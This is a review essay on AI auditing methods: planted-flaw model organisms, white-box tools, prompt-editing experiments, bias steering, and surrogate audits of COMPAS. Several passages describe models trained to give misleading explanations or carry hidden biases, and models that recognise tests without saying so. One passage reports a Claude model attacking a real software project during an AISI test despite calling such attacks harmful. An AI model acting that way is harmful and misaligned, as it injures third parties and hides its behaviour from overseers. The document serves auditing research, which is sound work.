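A white-box tool may appear to work only because the model would have revealed its secret to anyone who asked. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder. A tool that reads activations deserves credit only for what the auditor couldn't have learned by asking.

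Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on that credit. Let D be the questions and answers the auditor has seen, V the model's own explanation, W the output of a white-box tool, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Let A be the best accuracy anyone could achieve in predicting Y from the evidence in brackets and the new input. Then

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W adds about Y once the auditor knows everything else. If the explanation already determines how the model will answer, I is zero and no tool can help.

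For example, an auditor without the tool may think there is a 60 per cent chance that the model will answer yes to a new case. Guessing yes is right 60 per cent of the time. If the tool's output raises that chance to 90 per cent half of the time and lowers it to 30 per cent otherwise, the auditor guesses no when the chance is 30 per cent. Accuracy rises to 80 per cent, a gain of 20 points, compared with the formula's upper limit of 32. If the output changes the chance only to 70 or 50 per cent, the auditor has no reason to change the guess and gains nothing, though the formula's upper limit is still 10 points.

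The lower limit of zero also assumes an ideal reader, who ignores a tool that doesn't help. The AuditBench agent didn't always ignore such tools, so honesty steering could make it perform worse.

To measure the real gains, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small language models to follow hidden decision trees. Each model receives ten facts about a case, such as a car for sale, and answers yes or no using between one and four of them. The models fall into three groups of 240:

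- **No explanation.** The model learned only to answer yes or no.
- **Faithful explanation.** It also learned to give its true reasons.
- **Misleading explanation.** It learned to give confident reasons based on facts that its rule does not use.

An agent sees ten cases with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool. It writes a rule, and a language model applies that rule to the remaining 90 cases. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

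| What the agent has besides the ten cases | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model was the best method when it explained itself faithfully. When its explanation was absent or misleading, gradient-based attribution was the only kind of tool that reliably helped. Plain gradients and relevance patching, a refinement of them, beat the agent with no tool by about 3 to 5 percentage points, while no other white-box tool in the table beat it by more than half a point. A coding agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 variations and improved on relevance patching by only 1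 or 2 points.

Relevance patching revealed which facts mattered better than the accuracy figures show. In the no-explanation group, it raised the agent's F1 score for naming the right facts from 61.6 to 78.4. This score penalises both omissions and wrong additions. The agent often identified the facts the model used but not the exact cut-offs. For the largest trees, every method in the table was only 57 to 61 per cent accurate.

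Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed, by measuring what each tool's scores depended on for the car-buying models. Whether a fact was part of the hidden rule explained 56 per cent of the variation in scores for relevance patching, but only 2 per cent for the logit lens. For the lens, 47 per cent of the variation came from which fact was being scored. The lens could show that the model had represented a car's colour, for example, but not whether colour affected the decision.

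### How the flaw got into the model

A tool's success also depends on how researchers planted the flaw. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Some models might have been easier only because they misbehaved more often.

Szablewski and colleagues tested this by training 61 small models with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method was used. The tools' success still varied widely, and the methods that made a quirk easy to find differed between quirks. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance is unlikely to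 explain the variation.

The researchers then had new models learn the quirks by imitating the trained ones. Audits using activation oracles identified the right quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on directly trained models, but only 16.3 per cent on the imitators. Quirks also tended to be harder to find when they were worked into a model's original training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise.

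One possible reason is that planting a flaw can damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that the chat quality of 80 Pando models from the no-explanation group had fallen to 86 per cent of the original model's. One had learned to answer with a single yes or no, and gave no reasons when asked for an explanation. An auditor would find that suspicious in a real chatbot, but here it was only a side effect of the training.

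Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models with the same hidden rules, using a method that damaged them less. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality recovered most. Part of the lens's poor result in Pando may therefore come from the models rather than the lens.

The researchers next planted biases in medical models: tendencies to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, treat young patients aggressively and give Asian patients low doses. An agent audited 163 such models and was most successful with the racial bias and least successful with the age bias. The white-box tools all improved its results on the racial bias, but honesty steering worsened its results on the age bias.

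A bias was sometimes harder to see in less damaged models. A variant of the logit lens revealed more about the racial bias in models that kept more of their medical accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.49), but less about the gender bias in models that kept more of their chat quality (−0.40). Wang and colleagues stress that these are correlations, so they do not show that repairing a model would change what a tool can find in it.

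The answer key may also need checking. Kane and colleagues screened smaller versions of the AuditBench models for how clearly they showed their supposed behaviour, then tested their method on seven of them. A planted model can also have extra faults. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an error in their training data had taught some models to continue after an answer by writing the user's reply. An auditor who reported this fault would have been right but received no credit. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

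### What a hit or a miss implies

Planting flaws in models is the best way so far to compare tools, because every tool is tested on the same models and the results don't depend on anyone's opinion of an explanation. But a tool that ranks first on one family of models may not rank first on another, so a fair comparison needs flaws planted in several ways. It also needs models without planted flaws, which AuditBench and Pando lack.

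A high hit rate is harder to apply to a model in use. Liu and Yang's script found every planted flaw, so if it finds nothing in a hospital's model, the model probably has no large flaw of those three kinds. That result is little evidence against a fourth kind of flaw, or against effects as small as the reversal that GPT-6 Astra missed. To estimate the chance that the model is sound, the hospital would also need to know how common each kind of flaw is in practice, which no planted-flaw test can measure.

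Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool's failures are more informative than its successes. If a tool cannot find a short decision rule about ten labelled facts, it is unlikely to work on a real model, whose reasons may have no labels at all. This argument is reasonable if planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones. They may often be, because narrow training on one behaviour tends to leave obvious traces in the activations. But Wang and colleagues' results with retrained models suggest that planting a flaw can hide what a tool would otherwise show, so a failure on one family of models is not enough to dismiss a tool.

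*Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses planted behaviours to compare interpretability tools, says it is unclear whether uplift on planted flaws carries over to behaviour that arises by itself. So a deployer choosing a tool for an ordinary model should ask for results on ordinary models too.

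## Audits of behaviour that nobody planted

When nobody has planted a flaw in a model, auditors have no known answer to check their findings against. They cannot look up the cause of odd behaviour, and if they find nothing, they cannot tell how many problems they missed. They can still experiment by changing one thing and measuring whether the behaviour changes. If the system is closed and only its past scores are available, they can compare the scores it gave people with what later happened to them.

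### Editing the prompt

*Would this change your answer?* looks for causes of behaviour that arose by itself. The researchers built a pipeline called CHIVE, which works in four steps:

1. Send a target model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 answers to each.
2. Have another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, look for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of the answers to a prompt. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting that behaviour.
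3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collect 30 new answers each time, and count how many show the behaviour.
4. Have a judge model rate how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and discard the weak cases.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script. One function in the script multiplied a random fraction by a parameter called "max", rounded down, and added a parameter called "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers. The names "upper" and "lower" also produced the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma was evidently relying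 on the parameter names instead of working through the arithmetic.

One investigation looked at why a model had turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline. The user had written "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigating agent changed this to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

An investigation costs about one to two dollars, so an auditor could afford thousands. Its conclusions cover only the effect of the prompt, not what happens inside the model or what in its training led to the mistake. The researchers also warn that many of the agent's written explanations are probably partly wrong, so they base their measurements only on the counts.

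### Predicting the effect of an edit

The researchers then used these experiments to test tools that read activations. They turned each chosen experiment into a claim, such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this error occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if it had changed the rate by at most 15. A language model read the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also call one tool up to five times, but it could never run the edit.

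Each score below is an AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5. The test used 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| What the predictor has | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| An activation oracle as well | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| A natural-language autoencoder as well | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
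| A sparse autoencoder as well | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3 8B, either. The researchers also varied the number of tool calls and had Claude Fable 5 tune the prompts and settings overnight, but neither helped. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles and three had worked on natural-language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

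Their main explanation is that the tools' descriptions mention the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. They checked the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 true claims, meaning those where the edit did change the behaviour. Only 3 had a description that stated the connection. Vaguer clues appeared more often, for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. But adding these clues barely improved a prediction made from the conversation alone, raising its AUROC by just 0.001.

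Vague clues can also mislead the predictor. A user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. Without the autoencoder, the predictor noticed the default and gave a 56 per cent chance that the edit would matter. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and lowered its estimate to 32 per cent. More generally, the descriptions made the predictor more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that mattered and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that didn't.

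The researchers also suggest why the same kinds of tools had done better on planted flaws, including those in some AuditBench models. Narrow training tends to leave a concept active that doesn't belong in the conversation. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, for example, the auditor can look for a word that is active in the model but absent from the text. A natural mistake usually has its cause in the prompt, where nothing looks out of place. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers don't test it directly. They also can't tell whether the activations lack the causal information or the tools fail to extract it.

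The test probably favours a predictor that only reads the conversation. The agent chose its edits after reading the same conversation, so the claims mostly concern causes that a reader could think of. The test would rarely include causes that leave no trace in the text, which are the ones an auditor would most want to look for inside the model. Anyone who can send prompts can also run an edit instead of predicting its effect. The result is therefore mainly a warning about questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test and didn't say so. An auditor has less reason to trust a tool on those questions if it adds nothing on questions whose answers someone can check.

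Training a model to predict its own behaviour worked better. Two Qwen models trained on thousands of these experiments became much better at predicting whether an edit would change their answers. They came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without this training. But a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen3 8B predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did. The trained Qwen model had learned how it tends to behave, but there was no sign that it could introspect.

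### Steering a model towards a group

The researchers barred their predictors from changing activations because doing so comes close to running the experiment. Steering, which changes a model's activations, appeals to auditors for the same reason. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) uses it to look for bias in language models that make decisions about people. The usual test changes the gender stated in the prompt and compares the answers. A model could pass that test by ignoring the word "female" even if its answers still depend on the gender suggested by a first name. Cyberey and colleagues leave gender out of the prompt and change how the model represents it internally.

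They first find a vector v that runs from masculine to feminine in the model's activations, using sentences that have nothing to do with credit. They then replace the activations h for each applicant with

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

where v̂ is v rescaled to length 1, and ρ is how far h already lies along that direction, measured from the average for neutral text. Subtracting ρv̂ removes whatever gender the model had inferred from the rest of the profile. The term λv adds a chosen amount back, from −1 for masculine to 1 for feminine. The sensitivity score is the slope of a straight line through the model's outputs at 11 values of λ. If the probability of a "bad credit" verdict is 35 per cent at −1, 30 per cent at 0 and 25 per cent at 1, the score is −5 points.

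Cyberey and colleagues tried this on small open-weight models in four invented tasks. The table gives the gender results for credit scoring, in percentage points. A negative figure means fewer "bad credit" verdicts for women.

| Model | Stated gender | Strongly gendered first names | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
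| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

By the usual test, Llama 3.1 hardly distinguishes men from women, but steering suggests that it does. To check this, Cyberey and colleagues added first names to 1,000 applicant profiles without stating anyone's gender. Llama's gap, shown in the column for first names, came close to the steering result. This is good evidence that the model's output really depends on gender, because actual applicants have names. However, the result applies mainly to the most strongly gendered names, and the gap fell to 1.26 points with a slightly wider range.

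The columns also use different units. A slope is the change per unit of λ, and λ spans two units from masculine to feminine, so a slope of −5.11 implies a gap of about 10 points between the two ends. That is larger than the gap in any of the tests that used names or stated gender.

Another check was whether steering disturbed the rest of the decision. For each other factor, such as credit history, Cyberey and colleagues calculated

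influence = variance of the average output for each value of the factor / total variance of the output

For the five most influential factors, steering changed this figure by at most 0.01, while adding names changed it by up to 0.07. On the university admissions and medical tasks, steering and the usual test both showed little bias in most models, so steering doesn't indicate bias everywhere.

The most striking result is less secure. Saul-7B, a model for legal work, had to convict or acquit a defendant based on one sentence the defendant had spoken. Changing the sentence from standard English to African American dialect raised the conviction rate by 2.9 points. Steering from white to black with a vector derived from texts in the two dialects gave a score of 19.7, but a vector derived from texts in which people wrote as members of different racial groups gave only 4.6. Cyberey and colleagues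 attribute the difference to the vectors coming from different layers and having different scales. The dialect vector may also reflect informality as well as race.

At least one test of inputs and outputs did detect an effect of race on Saul-7B. When the prompt stated that the defendant was black, the conviction rate fell by 14.7 points. An auditor who reported only the 19.7-point rise would leave out this large effect in the opposite direction. Steering is more useful for raising a suspicion that an auditor can then test with realistic inputs, such as the names used in the credit test.

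### Comparing scores with outcomes

Steering requires access to the model's weights. Developers of commercial risk scores often won't even let outsiders submit new cases, leaving them with only records of past scores and outcomes. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) shows how to audit a score from such records.

They fit two transparent models to the same people. One is a surrogate, which learns to predict the score. The other, the outcome model, learns to predict the real outcome, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Both have the form

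prediction = constant + Σ (curve for each feature) + Σ (surface for each pair of features)

The auditor can plot every curve and subtract one model's curve from the other's. Suppose a mortgage adds 0.3 to a borrower's risk in the surrogate and 0.1 in the outcome model. People with mortgages then receive higher risk scores than their repayment records justify. The comparison needs a common scale, so Tan and colleagues sometimes had to transform the scores first so that they increased linearly with the log-odds of the outcome.

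The method was tested on two police scores whose contents were partly public. The first used a simple formula to estimate whether a person stopped in New York was carrying a weapon. It gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. From 126,457 records with 40 features, the surrogate recovered these weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The second score came from a Chicago list of people at risk of being involved in a shooting. The published data had 16 features, and the police said they used 8 of them. The surrogate gave weight only to those 8, which did not include race or sex.

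Tan and colleagues also applied the method to Lending Club, a company that arranged loans between individuals. From 2007 to 2008, during the American housing crisis, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more than it did from 2009 onwards. The company's scores showed the same pattern, but much more weakly. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company was slow to update its model. The auditor didn't have to suspect mortgages beforehand, because they could look through all the curves for places where the curves differed.

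For COMPAS, the American score for the risk of reoffending, the two models agreed closely on the effect of prior offences but disagreed on race and sex. Compared with the outcomes, the surrogate overstated the risk for black defendants and for women, and understated it for white defendants and for men. Tan and colleagues point out that the outcomes are a doubtful standard, because past discrimination may have affected them. The outcomes also come from ProPublica's data, and Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important problem in the datasets built to study reoffending within two years.

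A more serious problem is that the surrogate did not match COMPAS closely. Its typical error was 2 points on COMPAS's scale of 1 to 10, enough to turn a low risk score of 4 into a medium one of 6. A random forest did no better, so the surrogate's simple form probably did not cause the error. A shortage of data probably did not cause it either, since adding 3,000 people reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98.

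The likelier reason is that COMPAS uses information that ProPublica didn't have. Tan and colleagues devised a test for this. Suppose a score takes account of unemployment, unemployed people reoffend more often, and the auditor's data don't record who has a job. Both models will then make errors about the same people, so their errors will be correlated. The correlation was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. The test can't detect the kind of missing feature a defendant would most want to know about, which is one that affects the score but has nothing to do with reoffending.

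### Three surrogates for COMPAS

The best-known surrogate for COMPAS comes from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. It is a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and uses a defendant's race, sex, age, prior offences, current charge and later reoffending to predict whether COMPAS rated them medium or high risk. ProPublica concluded that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than comparable white defendants to be rated medium or high risk.

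That figure depends on which defendants one compares. For a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and doesn't reoffend, the published coefficients give a 17.9 per cent chance of a higher rating if he is white and 25.9 per cent if he is black, which is 45 per cent higher. With five prior offences, the chances are 45 and 57 per cent, so the black man's is only 26 per cent higher.

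Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, object mainly to how the regression handles age. It puts defendants into three bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Everyone within a band counts as the same age. (The first version of the paper, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), said incorrectly that ProPublica had assumed a straight line.)

To find out how COMPAS really used age, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest score that anybody of each age had received. These people mostly had no criminal record, so age should account for nearly all of their score. The company's guide gave a formula in which age had a straight-line effect, but the lowest scores followed a line with two bends:

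- up to about 33, the score falls by 0.056 for each year of age
- from 33 to 50, it falls by 0.033 a year
- after 50, it falls by 0.021 a year

On this curve, the scores of a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old differ by 0.78 because of age, yet ProPublica's regression puts them in the same age band. It puts a 24-year-old and a 26-year-old in different bands, though their scores differ by only 0.11. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger. If those in the middle band were 30 on average and the white defendants 36, age alone would make the black defendants' scores 0.29 higher, and the regression would attribute that difference to race.

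Rudin and colleagues subtracted this age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder. Boosted trees had a typical error of 0.521 without race as an input and 0.506 with it. They concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history.

A small improvement in average error is poor evidence that a feature matters little to the people it affects. If two equally large groups differed by a fixed 0.25 points, accounting for that gap would reduce the error by about as much as adding race did. On the age curve, a young defendant would have to be four or five years younger to gain 0.25 points. An effect of that size, which some people would call weak, could move a defendant from one rating to the next.

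Rudin and colleagues also had no answers to the 12 questions about work and education or the 10 about drugs and alcohol that COMPAS uses for its general score. They acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their hypotheses. They make the same criticism of the surrogate that Tan and colleagues built. If young people tend to give certain answers to the missing questions, a surrogate may attribute the effect of those answers to age.

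The three analyses therefore reached different conclusions from much the same records:

| Analysis | How the surrogate treats age | Conclusion about race |
|---|---|---|
| ProPublica | Three bands | Black defendants are 45 per cent more likely to get a higher rating |
| Tan and colleagues | A flexible curve | Black defendants' scores are higher than their reoffending warrants |
| Rudin and colleagues | A line with two bends, fitted to the lowest scores | At most a weak effect beyond age and criminal history |

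The two analyses differ even on age. In the surrogate from Tan and colleagues, 18- and 19-year-olds have a low risk, whereas on the curve from Rudin and colleagues, the youngest defendants have the highest scores.

Northpointe, which makes COMPAS and trades as equivant, replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description for practitioners. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answer in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that it is an equation and that readers would naturally take it for one. The company also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin, Wang and Coker had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link between the score and criminal history. Outsiders struggled even to establish how many inputs the score had. Many papers said 137, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*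 says that most of those questions assess people's needs and don't enter the risk score.

Rudin and colleagues conclude that courts should use models anyone can read. Until courts do, an auditor of a secret score could report a range for how much the score might depend on race. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici did this for COMPAS in 2019. They took all the surrogates of a given type that matched its scores well and found which depended most and least on race. If the range includes both "hardly at all" and "a great deal", the records can't settle how much the score depends on race, and a single surrogate would hide that uncertainty.

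ProPublica's finding about false positive rates doesn't depend on a surrogate model or on assumptions about how COMPAS works. Among defendants who didn't reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of the black defendants and 23 per cent of the white defendants as medium or high risk. Rudin and colleagues show that a model based on age alone is about as unfair by this measure, which bears on how to explain the gap and whether to blame COMPAS for it. Studies that check only whether a score predicts well also need no assumptions about how it works. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, for example, examines the score's accuracy at a jail in New Mexico and argues that such tools need repeated checks because the jail's population changes over time.

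### How developers use these tools

Companies that build language models have the weights and training data and can query the models as often as they like, so they can usually run an experiment instead of fitting a surrogate. They use interpretability tools for questions that experiments answer badly. According to *Would this change your answer?*, Anthropic did this in its system cards (the reports it publishes about a model's testing) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5. It looked for signs that a model had recognised a test without saying so, was thinking about how a grader would mark it, or had negative emotions it didn't express. Nobody knows the true answers, and Anthropic presents most of these findings with warnings about how far to trust them.

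Developers often defend the tools as a source of ideas to test by other means. CHIVE also examined this use, taking four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder's output had suggested a cause for a Claude model's odd behaviour. One was the rigged calculator case, in which the model answered 491 although its tool had returned 492. Two Claude models trained before the cases were published were given a description of each behaviour, without the cause, and asked for five possible explanations.

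In the calculator case, both language models put the right cause first in all ten attempts, which was that the model being studied had worked out the sum itself and trusted its own answer. For a model that planned its rhymes ahead, the older language model put the right cause first in only two of ten attempts, but among its first three suggestions in eight. Across all four cases, the right cause was among the first three suggestions at least 60 per cent of the time. People who already knew the answers wrote the descriptions, which may have helped, and four cases are very few. Still, an auditor who wants ideas about a single odd behaviour can try asking a language model first, which takes much less work.

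When a behaviour has several plausible causes, replaying the event with one thing changed is often the best way to tell them apart. The UK AI Security Institute did this after a Claude model attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test. In the replay, described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks didn't fall, which counts against the explanation that the model attacked only because nobody had told it the target was real.

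The replay can't show whether the model believed what it was told. A model that suspects a test may treat such a statement as part of the test, and editing the prompt again won't necessarily change that. When the institute asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so its stated judgement didn't reliably predict what it did. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over fully to real use. A natural next experiment would be to steer a model away from "this is a test" and replay the scenario, if the steering vector could first pass checks like the ones with names.

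Anthropic has also moved interpretability from occasional investigations to routine monitoring. In the team's "Interpretability team priorities update" of December 2026, Jack Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team will concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Work on tools that translate activations into text is progressing better, and these tools are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

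This is compatible with the tools' failure in the CHIVE test. A monitor only has to pick out conversations that deserve a closer look, not explain why the model acted as it did. A description that mentions deception may be enough for that, even if it gets the details wrong. False alarms are still a problem when misconduct is rare. Suppose 10 conversations in 100,000 involve serious misconduct, and a monitor flags 9 of them along with 1 per cent of the rest. Reviewers would have to read about 1,000 harmless conversations to find those 9. That is feasible, but a company that automatically blocked every flagged conversation would be wrong 99 times in 100.

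## Whether auditors agree and read the evidence correctly

The three analyses of COMPAS used much the same records but reached different conclusions about race, because the analysts made different but defensible choices. Anyone who relies on an audit needs to know how much such choices affect the result, and whether the people or language models that read a tool's output draw the right conclusions from it.

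### Repeating a circuit analysis

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much an analyst's choices change the account of a neural network. The network was GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and the task was to finish sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to" with the right name. A circuit is a part of the network thought to perform the task, in this case a subset of its 32,491 connections. To find one, an analyst must choose a search algorithm, a way of disabling the rest of the network, a measure of how well the circuit does alone, and a threshold, among other things. Mahale took every option from published work and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold and 8,279 did not.

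A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement that a company could put in the technical file the EU AI Act requires. The statement gives the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its spread (sparse, moderate or distributed).

The flip rate is the chance that two combinations, picked at random, lead to different statements:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

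where N is the number of combinations and n is the number that lead to each statement. Suppose ten analysts study the same model. Five of them name the early layers, three the late layers and two the middle layers. Of the 45 possible pairs of analysts, 14 agree and 31 disagree, so the flip rate is 69 per cent.

Mahale's flip rate was 73.2 per cent. The most common conclusion, drawn from 41 per cent of the circuits, was that the behaviour comes from a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, drawn from 28 per cent, was that it comes from a sparse circuit in the late layers. A regulator who received both would have contradictory accounts of the same model doing the same task.

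Much of this disagreement is between tiny circuits and huge ones. A third of the circuits had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000. The largest circuits all led to the same statement, and the counts imply that it was the commonest one. Holding the size fixed therefore lowers the flip rate more than anything else Mahale tried:

| What is the same for both analysts | Flip rate |
|---|---|
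| Only the model, the task and the software | 73.2% |
| Also the measure of how well the circuit does | 59.4% |
| Also the size of the circuit | 27.5% |
| Also the size of the circuit, and the statement names only the layers | 27.1% |

(Each row after the first adds its condition to the first row only.) Even the 27 per cent figure looks better than it should, because it includes the largest circuits, which never disagreed. For circuits of up to 2,000 connections, the flip rate ranged from 34 to 58 per cent, depending on size.

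The evidence is against one possible defence, that the circuits are different descriptions of a single mechanism. If they were, they should get the same sentences right and the same ones wrong. On average, two circuits agreed on about 60 per cent of the sentences, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. The typical pair also shared only 4 per cent of their connections.

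### Random circuits and the filing criterion

Mahale also drew random circuits of the same sizes. When circuits of equal size were compared, the flip rate was 27 per cent for the real ones and 42 per cent for the random ones. The search does find something, but not reliably enough for two analysts to count on agreeing. Overall, the random circuits had a lower flip rate than the real ones, at 67.7 per cent, because a random circuit of 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the network and so always produces the same statement.

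As a remedy, Mahale proposes a rule for what a company may file. The company lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, runs them all, and finds the share that leads to the commonest statement. It may file that statement if

share of the commonest statement ≥ 1 − tolerance

With a tolerance of 20 per cent, the loosest that Mahale considered, 80 per cent of the settings have to agree, but only 41 per cent did. Agreement on a much vaguer statement, with only two possible versions, was 73 per cent, which is also below the threshold.

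An advantage of the rule is that a regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are right. But it measures agreement rather than truth, and a company could pass by listing few settings or filing a statement too vague to be wrong. Prescribing every setting would guarantee agreement, but those settings might not reveal the real mechanism. The rule therefore works better as a minimum requirement than as proof. A statement that passes still needs to be tested on the original model, for example by changing a component and checking that the output changes as the statement implies.

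The figures come from one small model and one task. Larger models have more places for a circuit to be, which could raise or lower the flip rate. Mahale had planned a repeat on a second small model but not yet run it. The mix of settings was also uneven, because 78 per cent of circuits failed the threshold under one measure and almost none did under another. The study doesn't cover the attribution graphs that Anthropic builds from transcoders. The 73 per cent figure therefore can't be taken as the error rate of interpretability in general, but a company that wants to file a circuit now has a reason to show how much its own statement depends on the settings.

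### Reports that cite the wrong evidence

Even repeatable evidence is useful only if the person writing the report reads it correctly. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested this with a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as the report writer. For each of 60 passages from laws and policies on AI, the model had to identify who must do what and cite evidence for each finding. It repeated the task under ten conditions, producing 600 reports.

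The passage and instructions stayed the same, and only the extra evidence changed. Some reports had extracts that a program picked from the passage. Others had internal evidence about how another language model, Gemma 2 2B, processed the passage: sparse autoencoder features, logit lens results, steering results and short descriptions of activations. In a control condition, the internal evidence came from a different case, and nobody told the writer.

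Reviewers wrote reference answers before they saw any reports, then scored 240 reports from 1 to 5. A high score is good in every column except the last.

| Extra evidence | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

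In 39 of the 60 control reports, the content was mostly right (a score of 4), but the reviewers gave the worst possible score for misuse of evidence. This can happen because the writer can get the answer from the passage in front of it. For example, a Chinese regulation requires inspectors to keep what they learn confidential and lets anyone report a violation. The control report got the confidentiality rule partly right but supported it with evidence about transparency from a different case. A reader who checked only the conclusions would probably have passed it. Only 3 of the 39 reports contained any warning that the evidence was weak.

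The misuse scores need careful reading, because a writer with only extracts has no internal evidence to misuse, and a writer with evidence from the wrong case misuses it by citing any of it. The citation counts are more informative. Reports cited about 10 pieces of evidence each whether or not the internal evidence belonged to the case, and they cited 93 per cent of the available autoencoder features when those were relevant and 96 per cent when they weren't. The writer evidently wasn't checking relevance, even though its instructions said to cite only what directly supported a finding.

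Adding internal evidence to the extracts made reports more useful in 17 cases, less useful in 3 and no different in 40, but it led to some misuse in all 60. Yoo suggests that the extracts help the writer stick to the passage. However, the combined evidence averaged 23 items, compared with 3 for the extracts alone, so the gain may come from having more material. The differences in correctness among the first three rows are too small to draw conclusions from. When two reviewers scored the same reports, they gave the same correctness score only 48 per cent of the time, though they agreed well on misuse.

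The experiment tests misuse of internal evidence better than it tests whether such evidence helps, because what a regulation requires depends on its text, and the activations of a model that reads it can add little. An auditor who wants to know why a model behaves badly has much more reason to examine its internals. Qwen 2.5 7B is also small and old by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger model might notice that the evidence doesn't fit. A company that uses a language model to draft audits can easily check this by running the same control on its own system.

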